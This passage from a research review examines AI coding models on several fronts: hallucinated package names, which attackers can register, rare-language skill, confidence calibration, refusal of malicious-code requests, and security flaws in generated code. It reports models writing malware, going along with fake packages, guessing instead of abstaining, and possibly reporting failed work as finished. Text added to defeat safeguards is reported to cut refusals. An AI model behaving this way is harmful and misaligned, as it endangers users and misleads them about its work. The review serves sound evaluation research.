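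The 22.2% figure is therefore probably too high, and it can't show whether larger models invent fewer crates. Zheng and colleagues caution that a crate name in source code isn't enough to cause an attack, because Rust downloads a crate only if the project's `Cargo.toml` file lists it.

### Defenses and their costs

Djire and colleagues compared seven defenses. The table shows average rates per mention for three of them, again weighting each model equally. *Retrieval* searches the registry and adds five relevant packages to the prompt. In *self-refinement*, the model reviews and revises its own answer.

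| Language | No defense | Most likely token | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |

Giving the models real package names through retrieval nearly closed the gap between Python and the two less common languages, Ruby and Rust. This suggests that the models had invented more packages in Ruby and Rust mainly because they knew fewer of the real names. In JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse, and Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm search index or its settings.

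Always choosing the most likely token needs no extra data or computing, and it gave the most useful recommendations of the methods scored for usefulness. The four more elaborate ways of steering token choice gave mixed results and sometimes damaged the code. With one of them, 29% of the Rust programs from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had syntax errors. Djire and colleagues did not test retrieval on complete programs, so its effect on code quality is unknown.

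Further training can reduce invention much more, but it can also lower a model's programming ability. Spracklen and colleagues trained two open models on answers from which they had removed all the invented packages. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. For CodeLlama 7B, the rate fell from 26.3% to 10.3% and the test score from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-refinement lowered DeepSeek's rate to 13.0% but barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify almost any package name as valid.

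In the Rust-only study, self-refinement lowered the measured rates of invented packages by two to three points, and retrieval lowered them by at most two. If many of the flagged names were actually types and modules, a list of real crates would probably not have removed them.

Looking up every package before installing it catches invented names that nobody has registered, but not ones that an attacker has registered. Krishna and colleagues suggest comparing names with a list of packages that existed before the model's training data ended. A malicious package registered after that date would fail the check, but so would any genuine new package that a model found by searching the web.

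### Does less data mean more invention?

The results for Ruby and Rust fit the claim that models invent more packages in languages with less training data. But the languages differ in other ways that affect the count.

The size of a language's package registry affects the count of invented packages. A made-up name is more likely to match a real package by chance in a larger registry, and it is then counted as correct. In January 2025, npm had about 3.4 million packages, PyPI 605,000 and crates.io 170,000. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended the Python package `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. The package exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool.

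Suppose a model guesses 100 package names in each of two languages, and 30 of the guesses happen to exist in the larger registry but only 5 in the smaller one. The count would be 70 invented packages for the larger registry and 95 for the smaller, even though the model was guessing in both. Krishna and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for JavaScript's low rate, and the rates in their three languages fall as registry size increases.

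The tasks can also favor one language. Djire and colleagues based theirs on the 1,000 most popular packages in each language, and the thousandth most popular Ruby package is probably more obscure than the thousandth in Python. Krishna and colleagues used the same tasks in every language, and Rust's result was less than two points worse than Python's. Their comparison may even be unfair to Rust, since one task was to work with Flask, a Python web framework.

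Tests with planted names give yet another order. Dasu and colleagues asked 17 open models to use packages and other components that don't exist. A good answer would point this out, but the models often wrote code for them anyway, usually without any warning:

| Planted item | Share of answers that went along with it |
|---|---|
| JavaScript packages | 94% |
| Rust crates | 87% |
| C header files | 76% |
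| Go modules | 63% |
| Python modules | 63% |
| Java programming interfaces | 33% |

JavaScript and Java both have plenty of public code, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. The ranking is approximate, because there were only 12 prompts for JavaScript packages and 10 for Rust crates. Dasu and colleagues also made up the names by hand, so some may have been more convincing. Wording also mattered. Across the whole test, which included impossible tasks as well, models went along with 64% of requests presented as internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Larger models did only slightly better on the JavaScript and Rust names. The four smallest accepted all of them, and the five largest accepted 85%.

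When Djire and colleagues planted fake package names in prompts, all eight models did worst in Ruby and best in Rust, although Rust had been the worst on average without planted names. They reused fake Python and JavaScript names for both languages, and these may have looked more out of place in Rust. Planted names mostly test whether a model questions what a user tells it, rather than whether it remembers which packages exist.

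Comparisons within one language avoid several of these problems, because the registry and naming rules stay the same. Spracklen and colleagues compared prompts on topics popular in 2023 with prompts on topics popular before then. All 16 models invented more Python packages for the recent topics, by about 10% on average. The researchers attributed this partly to each model's training cutoff. But the five models in the 2026 repeat, whose training data extends beyond 2023, also had higher rates on the 2023 topics. A more likely reason is that people have had less time to write about newer packages, so models have seen their names less often. The theory about facts that appear only once would predict this, though recent topics may also be harder in other ways.

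The amount of data therefore seems to matter, both within Python and for small models in Ruby and Rust. But it doesn't reliably predict which of two languages will have more invented packages, and the results for stronger models are mixed. In the count by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-4o invented a package in 11.0% of its Rust answers and 3.5% of its Python answers, while Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so in 0.2% of its Rust answers and 4.8% of its Python answers. The only Rust count that includes GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the doubtful one.

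### Languages that nobody has counted

None of these studies counted invented packages in R, Julia, Perl or Haskell, although the same method would work because all four languages have public registries. R appears only in a check of whether Python package names that models invented were real packages in another language. Of the 76,489 invented names, 6,705 existed in JavaScript and 293 in R. Djire and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of Go, where invented packages are especially hard to spot because they look like realistic web addresses.

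R would be a particularly useful language to test because its main registry, CRAN, has only a little over 20,000 packages, far fewer than Rust's crates.io. If accidental matches have a large effect on the count, models should look worse in R than in Rust even when they know both equally well. Researchers could check this by also recording whether each real package suits the task, as Djire and colleagues did with their usefulness score.

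## Knowledge and confidence in rare programming languages and technical fields

Models write much worse programs in very rare languages than in popular ones, but the strongest coding agents can close most of the gap by running and revising their code. It is less clear whether models' confidence reflects their weaknesses. One comparison of 37 programming languages found that models were more overconfident in the rarer ones, but problems with its measurements make the result hard to rely on. Tests of factual knowledge in law, medicine and other fields show that a model can have more knowledge than other models and still guess more often.

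### Very rare languages

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes, puzzles or experiments, not for practical work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five that have little public code but can in principle express any program that Python can. Its 80 problems range from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program counted as a solution only if it produced exactly the right output in six tests.

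Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted the problems under five ways of prompting. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than nine:

| Language | How people write it | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, which the program can cross in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
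| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue from a play | 11 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks only | 125 | 0% |

The repository counts include only projects tagged with the language's name. On that count, Python has 684,596.

Every prompt included the language's documentation, so the models didn't have to remember the rules. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. With or without the examples, models that couldn't run their programs solved none of the problems beyond the easiest 20.

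These results don't isolate the effect of scarce training data, because the languages are also strange by design. Brainfuck has no multiplication command, so a programmer has to build multiplication out of single steps. The scores don't closely follow the repository counts either. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace or Brainfuck but the highest score.

Gleam and MoonBit, the two new languages that stand in for companies' private ones, are a better test of how scarce code affects models because they work much like mainstream languages. The models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or 2025, solved at most 1% of 227 hard problems in these two languages, but between 27% and 84% of the same problems in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket. That range overlaps with the range for Python and Java, so a model can do well in a language with far less code than Python. Scores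 collapsed only in Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no code.

### Agents that can run their own code

A coding agent is a model with tools for editing files and running programs. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the esoteric languages. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. The agents could run code as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. Each submission returned only how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed.

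The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column gives its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
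| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 had solved no Whitespace problems in the earlier test but solved all of them as an agent, so the low scores in *EsoLang-Bench* were not a fixed limit on what the model could do. The agents still differ far more in esoteric languages than on ordinary software work. Kimi K2.5 is within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 76 points behind it in the esoteric languages, so a good score in Python is a poor guide to how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar language.

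The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, rather than writing the code directly. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, and the resulting Brainfuck program of about 24,500 characters passed. Using Python allowed the agent to name memory cells and reuse working code instead of tracking every position itself, as it had to in Brainfuck.

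Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding generators. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. For GPT-5.4, generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones. For Opus 4.6, Rust generators worked somewhat less well. Even without generators, both agents solved about a third of the problems, several times the best Brainfuck score in the earlier test. Much of that improvement probably came from the agents' ability to run code repeatedly and keep working files between problems.

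Describing the technique to weaker agents hardly helped them. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice based on Opus 4.6's work. It solved 64 when it also got a library of working Python helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library.

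For the strongest agents, then, skill in a popular language can partly replace knowledge of a rare one. This may work less well in practical work, because a company with its own programming language usually needs code that its staff can read and maintain, and they may not be able to do that with thousands of characters of generated code.

### Confidence across 37 programming languages

A model that is weak in COBOL can still be honest about that weakness if its confidence in COBOL is also low. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested whether models' confidence matches their ability, using multiple-choice programming questions in 37 languages. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. The six models included GPT-4o, o1 and Mistral 7B, all now old. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but a few rare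 ones had far fewer, such as Ceylon with 90.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute confidence*, a model gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For *relative confidence*, it looked at two questions at a time and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each question, using rating systems that normally rank chess or video game players. They then defined overconfidence for model $M$ in language $D$ as

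$$\Delta(M, D) = \text{average confidence}(M, D) - \text{accuracy}(M, D)$$

In the reported results, the models were most overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. They were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models, such as Mistral 7B, were also more overconfident overall than stronger ones.

A model can produce this pattern by stating the same confidence everywhere while its accuracy varies, even if it isn't unusually bad at judging its own answers in rare languages. Psychologists have long debated whether the effect in humans is partly a statistical artifact of this kind. The cause matters little to a COBOL programmer who relies on the model's confidence, because wrong answers look as reliable as right ones.

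Three problems make the detailed results less convincing. The first is that relative confidence and accuracy measure different things. The researchers rescaled the confidence ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a rating was halfway between the lowest and highest, not that the model estimated a 50% chance of being right. If most models average near the middle of this scale, accurate models will look underconfident and inaccurate ones overconfident, regardless of how well they can assess their own ability.

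Some of the reported correlations also have the opposite sign from what the main claim predicts. One analysis found a correlation of 0.775 between accuracy and "overestimation", which would mean that models overestimated themselves more in the languages they knew best. But the researchers calculated overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, so it doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. They concluded that stated confidence becomes less reliable as performance improves. Their finding that training a model on a single programming language strengthens the effect uses the same measure, so it is equally hard to interpret.

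That analysis also appears to contain an error. The correlations and p-values for the 37 languages are exactly the same as those for the six models. A p-value of about 0.00000002 is plausible for a rank correlation across 37 languages but impossible with six models.

The correlations with rarity, which are 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68 depending on the popularity ranking used, are similarly ambiguous. In the discussion, the researchers describe them as showing more *overconfidence* in rarer languages, but the label on the results refers to "perceived performance", which is confidence itself. If the label is right, the models were more confident in rarer languages, which is much stranger than not lowering their confidence enough.

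The remaining evidence, a simple comparison of stated confidence with accuracy, gives some support to the idea that these older models didn't lower their confidence enough in rare programming languages, much as other models didn't in Swahili and Tamil. It doesn't give a reliable estimate of the problem's size or show whether newer models have it.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

The most extensive evidence on technical fields comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

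The questions have short, exact answers, such as the county of a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without web search or other tools, and their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

Another model sorts the answers into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). Jackson and colleagues then calculate two main scores. The *Omniscience Index*, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer:

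$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

The *hallucination rate* is the share of incorrect answers among all those that were not correct:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Suppose two models each get 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Index | 30 | 30 |
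| Hallucination rate | 75% | 17% |
| Share of attempted answers that were wrong | 33% | 20% |

Both models have the same index, but Model A answers more questions correctly and also guesses more. Its hallucination rate of 75% means that when it fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one three times out of four instead of declining to answer. The rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

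This distinction is useful for comparing familiar and unfamiliar fields. A model that is equally willing to guess in both will give more wrong answers in the unfamiliar one, but its hallucination rate will be about the same. The hallucination rate, unlike a count of wrong answers, therefore shows whether the model's willingness to admit ignorance has carried over.

### High accuracy with frequent guessing

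When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was joint first for accuracy, with 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures imply that it answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly, for an index of about -10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got only 16% right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so its index was slightly better, at about -6.

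Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude 4.1 Opus led the original test with an index of 4.8. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. But the improvement is real, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version than on the old one.

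Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 68%, but it still guesses often. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. It gave no answer, or only a partial one, to more than a third of the questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

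Newer models don't always guess less, either. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). Its shares of correct and incorrect answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so its index score didn't change. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 also ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination when it was released in June 2026.

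How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A doctor or lawyer might want an answer only if the chance is at least 90%. For that threshold, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed would subtract nine points for a wrong answer. On the current results, that rule would give Gemini 4 Carbon roughly 17 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about -130. The comparison is a little unfair, since the test didn't tell the models to use a 90% threshold, and Fable 5.1 might have answered fewer questions if it had.

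### Results by field and programming language

No model led in every field when the test began. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues note that Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An overall score can be a poor guide to the best model for a particular profession. By June 2026, Fable 5 was strong in the widest range of fields and programming languages, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

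These rankings don't show whether models are less reliable in one field than in another. Artificial Analysis colors each field in its chart from the best model to the worst, so a model that leads in both law and business looks equally strong in each, even if its scores are very different. The difficulty of the questions also depends on how the automated system selected them. If it chose more obscure facts in law than in business, models would score lower in law even if they knew just as much about it.

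Each of the six domains also mixes well-known subjects with obscure ones, so the domains don't form a scale from common to rare. A model might abstain sensibly on general contract law but guess about a little-known area of tax. A test of transfer would have to compare such subfields directly, using questions of similar difficulty. The original test is entirely in English and relies heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, so it doesn't measure how models handle rare subjects in low-resource languages.

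Scores for individual programming languages come closer to the comparison between common and rare. Dudov, in a short news article about models from late 2025, gives the three highest scores for each of five languages. The scores are on the same scale as the index, from -100 to 100:

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Claude Opus 4.5: 56 | Gemini 3 Pro: 34 | GPT-5.2: 29 |
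| JavaScript | Gemini 3 Pro: 56 | Gemini 3 Flash: 54 | Claude Opus 4.5: 50 |
| Go | Claude Opus 4.5: 54 | GPT-5.2: 30 | Gemini 3 Pro: 24 |
| Swift | Gemini 3 Pro: 56 | Gemini 3 Flash: 52 | GPT-5.2: 44 |
| R | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 38 | Claude Opus 4.5: 36 | Gemini 3 Flash: 28 |

Scores don't consistently fall as public code becomes scarcer. R has much less public code than Python and the lowest top score, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20 points lower in R than in Python. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 points higher in Swift than in Python, although Python is much more widely used.

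The differences may also be partly due to chance. Every score outside Python is an even number, as it would be if each of those languages had only 50 questions. Changing one answer from right to wrong would then lower the score by four points. The index also combines knowledge with willingness to guess, so Claude Opus 4.5's lower score in R could mean that it knew less, guessed more, or both. Separate accuracy and hallucination figures for each language would show which.

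### What running code and reading documentation can add

In programming, unlike in most technical fields, a model doesn't have to rely on its own confidence. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistake. Tests can catch programs that run but produce the wrong output. An agent that is overconfident in Gleam can discover its error within seconds, while a model that misstates a court ruling gets no such warning unless it looks up the case.

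However, the agent needs enough skill to use what it learns. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times agents could run their code on each problem, from three to unlimited. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit rose. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom no matter how often it ran its code. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck.

Tests also catch only the mistakes they check for. Sharma and colleagues found that agents' own quick checks of handwritten Brainfuck often missed unusual cases that the hidden tests covered. An agent could therefore have good reason to believe its program worked and still be wrong. In a rare language, it may also misunderstand the rules in the same way when writing the program and the tests. Even a program that passes every test of its output can be insecure.

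Documentation can supply missing facts, but it doesn't replace experience with a language. Full documentation didn't prevent the very low scores in *EsoLang-Bench*. Giagnorio and colleagues compared adding relevant documentation or solved examples to prompts in Gleam and MoonBit with training models further on the little public code available. The extra training helped most, raising scores on the hard problems to about 15%. Scores rose above 25% when they retrained a base model on the new language and then added the changes that instruction training had produced in another copy of the same model. That is a large improvement on 1%, but far below the results in Python.

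A model also has to recognize when it needs to look something up and know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find irrelevant information. Lookup is therefore least reliable on topics where a model knows too little to tell what it is missing.

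Even when a test exposes an error, the user benefits only if the agent reports it. In the esoteric-language test, an agent that had used up its three submissions had results showing that none of its programs had passed all the hidden tests. To be honest, it only had to report those results, which didn't require good calibration. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 76 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. Sharma and colleagues counted only the problems that each agent solved, so its score would be the same whether it described the failed programs as broken or as finished.

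## Refusal of harmful code requests and secure coding by language

A program can work as requested and still do harm, either because the user asked for malware or because the code contains a security flaw. Coding models seem to refuse requests for harmful programs less often than requests for harmful explanations, although the main evidence is unpublished. Very few studies have measured whether models also refuse less often in rarer programming languages. Security flaws are better studied and vary widely between languages, but library defaults and language design explain much of the variation.

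### Explanations and working code

A user who asks a model to explain how malware works still needs skill to turn the explanation into a working attack, but a user who asks it to write the malware can get a program that is ready to run. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) note in *RMCBench* that the datasets developers use to teach refusal consist almost entirely of prose and lack malicious code. A model might therefore learn to refuse in conversation but not while programming, much as it might learn to refuse in English but not in Yoruba.

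Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, cite their own unpublished test of 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all the requests for harmful explanations, but their refusal rates for matched code requests were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower. (The text has the models "complying" with code requests at lower rates, which must be a slip for "refusing".)

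All 13 models had a gap in the same direction, but outsiders can't yet check the prompts or the grading. The two kinds of request also seem to be "matched" only in coming from the same collection, AdvBench, not in topic. AdvBench includes prompts about weapons, fraud and disinformation as well as malware. If models refuse questions about weapons more readily than questions about malware, some of the gap comes from the topic rather than the request for code.

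Chen and colleagues gave 11 models, released between 2022 and 2024, 282 prose requests for malicious programs and 191 requests to complete or translate malicious code included in the prompt. The models refused 40.4% of the prose requests and 11.5% of the requests that included code. For GPT-4, the rates were 53.9% and 8.9%. The output was code in both cases, so the models were apparently worse at recognizing harm in code than in prose. Among the prose requests, the models refused 60.8% of those that contained an openly malicious term and 28.4% of those that did not.

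The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness, because the completion tasks left out fewer than four lines on average. Filling them in added little to a program the user already had, but the grading still counted the answer as harmful. By contrast, in RedCode, a 2024 test of coding agents that Young and Moody review, agents rejected risky instructions less often when they were written in ordinary language than in code.

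Specializing in code doesn't reliably weaken refusal either. Chen and colleagues found that CodeLlama 13B refused 30.7% of all requests, compared with 48.8% for the general-purpose Llama 2 13B. But another code model, DeepSeek Coder 7B, had the second-highest refusal rate of the 11 models, at 44.2%.

### Why published refusal rates can't be compared

Young and Moody reviewed 13 public collections of malicious-code prompts, which were released between July 2023 and October 2025 and contain from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. Some contain plain requests, some add text meant to defeat safeguards, and others spread a request over several messages or give it to an agent. In one collection, MalwareBench, the average refusal rate fell from 60.9% for plain requests to 39.9% for requests with such text.

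Many collections also mix requests for code with requests for explanations, so the same model can look much safer on one collection than on another. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for harmful explanations and 50% of requests for harmful programs. AdvBench has 520 prompts, of which 129 ask for code, so the model would refuse about 84% overall. On RMCBench, where nearly every prompt asks for code, it would refuse about 50%.

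Young and Moody built a prompt bank that separates requests for code from requests for knowledge. They introduced it in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) and expanded it in *Code as a Weapon* (2026). They combined existing collections, removed duplicates and, in some cases, kept only prompts phrased as requests for code. Five language models then labeled each prompt as asking for code or knowledge, and the label chosen by at least three of them became final.

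| | First version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Source collections | 4 | 8 |
| Prompts labeled | 3,133 | 6,675 |
| Agreement between judges (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.876 | 0.767 |
| Code requests in the final bank | 1,554 | 4,748 |
| Knowledge requests in the final bank | 388 | 1,923 |

Fleiss' kappa compares the judges' observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

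Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can mislead when nearly all the prompts are of one kind. Judges who each labeled a random 99% of prompts as code would agree about 98% of the time, so 98% observed agreement would give a kappa of about zero. This happened in four of the eight collections, where the judges agreed on 85% to 99% of labels but kappa was close to zero or slightly negative.

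The expanded version kept one of the original judges and replaced the other four, one of them with a newer version of the same model. The new panel's final label matched the old panel's on 94.45% of the prompts that both labeled, so the labels don't seem to depend much on the choice of judges. But all the judges were language models, so their agreement doesn't show that people would assign the same labels.

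The bank also labels only the requests, so the answers still have to be graded. None of the 13 collections reports how well independent raters agreed on what counted as a refusal. Chen and colleagues did check their judge, GPT-4, against people on 269 answers. It recognized all 60 refusals, but classed 27 of the 38 irrelevant or unusable answers as harmful. Many of these were meaningless fragments of code. Models would probably produce more such fragments in a rare programming language, so a judge that makes this error would overstate how dangerous they are there.

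### Refusal in rare programming languages

None of the 13 collections appears to contain requests for the same harmful program in several programming languages, as a parallel test would require. Young and Moody classify the collections by input form, number of turns and request style, but not by programming language. Refusal in niche programming languages is therefore largely unmeasured.

The nearest substitute comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared refusals by programming language for requests that included malicious code. Models refused 15.8% of these requests when the code was in Python, 4.3% when it was in Go and none when it was in Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. Chen and colleagues suggest that models recognize harm best in Python because they were trained on more Python code than code in the other languages.

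The breakdown only weakly supports that explanation. The 191 prompts covered nine languages, so some languages had few prompts, and the programs differed in purpose as well as language. The translation tasks asked for JavaScript when the original was in Python, and for Python otherwise. The results therefore concern how well models recognize harmful code they read, not whether they refuse to write it in a particular language. All nine languages are widely used, so the test can't show what happens in less common languages such as Racket or Gleam.

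Refusal may hold up better across programming languages than across human ones, because someone who asks in English for a harmful program in Racket has still stated its purpose in English, the language of most of the model's safety training. A request to extend existing Racket code may be riskier, because the only sign of harm could be in a language the model reads poorly.

A future test would also have to distinguish models that refuse to write harmful code from models that can't write it. In JAWS-Bench, one of the newer collections, coding agents accepted an average of 61% of harmful requests written in prose, but only 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish. In Gleam, where models fail at nearly all hard programming tasks, the share of attacks that ran would probably be much lower, even if the models refused nothing.

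### Security flaws that nobody asked for

Users rarely ask for secure code, but they expect a program to stop strangers from reading their files or forging logins. Writing secure code without being told to is therefore also a safety behavior, and researchers can test it by running attacks against the finished program.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison by language, tested 32 models on 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task described a function with a possible security weakness but didn't mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total. The researchers ran every program through ordinary tests, then gave it an input designed to exploit the weakness.

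They measured the share of working programs that were insecure. If $p$ programs pass the ordinary tests and $b$ of those also pass the security test, this share is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{p - b}{p}$$

The abbreviation stands for conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure. Leaving out broken programs affects the comparison when a model writes fewer working programs in one language than in another. Suppose a model writes 100 programs in each of two languages, and 90 work in the first but only 50 in the second. If 30 of the working programs in each language are insecure, the rate is 33% in the first language and 60% in the second. Dividing by all 100 programs instead would give 30% for both.

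C had the highest average rate, followed by Go and C++, then JavaScript and Python. C was the worst in 27 of the 32 models. It was still the worst when the researchers counted only the 15 types of weakness that the benchmark tests in all five languages, so its position doesn't depend on being tested for different weaknesses. Memory-handling errors, for which C is notorious, don't explain it either. The researchers kept the memory-safety tasks separate, and these had the lowest rate in every model.

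Newer models write more secure code overall, yet 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but were insecure. In four of the seven model families, C improved less than any other language between the oldest and newest models. But a high rate of insecure code in C is not inevitable, since C improved the most in OpenAI's models, and the newest of these had the smallest differences between languages of any family.

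### The May 2026 comparison and a result for Rust

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. They took ten partly written Python programs, each built around a common weakness, and recreated them by hand in the other three languages. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed each program ten times. The researchers then tried three ways of prompting for safer code, and further training on secure examples.

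Further training worked best, and the fixes overall reduced weaknesses more in Python than in the other languages. They eliminated one common database weakness but were less effective against poor checking of user input, and some introduced new flaws. The larger reduction in Python is consistent with secure coding being easier to teach in a language with more training data. However, the scenarios were originally written for Python, and ten scenarios are too few to rule out other explanations.

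The detection method adds more doubt. The researchers used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it. In an earlier study of GitHub Copilot's code, cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the target weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%. If CodeQL misses more weaknesses in some languages than in others, its results could show false differences between them or hide real ones.

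Neither comparison includes a low-resource language. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) includes Rust, which some researchers put in that category. All five open coding models in the paper wrote secure code less often in Rust (64% to 79% of the time) than in Python (78% to 88%). But they did even worse in C and C#, which both have plenty of public code, so the amount of training data can't explain the order.

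### Language design and library defaults

The same weakness can be common in one language and almost absent in another because their libraries differ. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that when a task involved checking the digital signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the C programs did so incorrectly, compared with 4% in Python. Python's library requires the programmer to specify which signing method to accept before it reads a token, so almost every Python program did. The models may have been no better at handling signatures in Python than in Go.

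Python programs were the least secure where Python's tools were less safe. On a task that required loading data from an untrusted source, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the working JavaScript programs. The Python task came with an unsafe loading function already imported, and most programs used it, while the JavaScript library was safe by default. C programs that displayed user input on a web page usually failed to neutralize harmful text, because the model had to write its own function to do this, whereas Python and Go need only a single call.

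These differences are therefore weak evidence about transfer. A model could be equally inclined to write secure code in every language and still produce insecure code at very different rates, because the same protection can take one line in Python and twenty in C. The quality of the training data matters as well as the amount. C programmers have published decades of code, much of it insecure, and a model that imitates it faithfully will reproduce the flaws.

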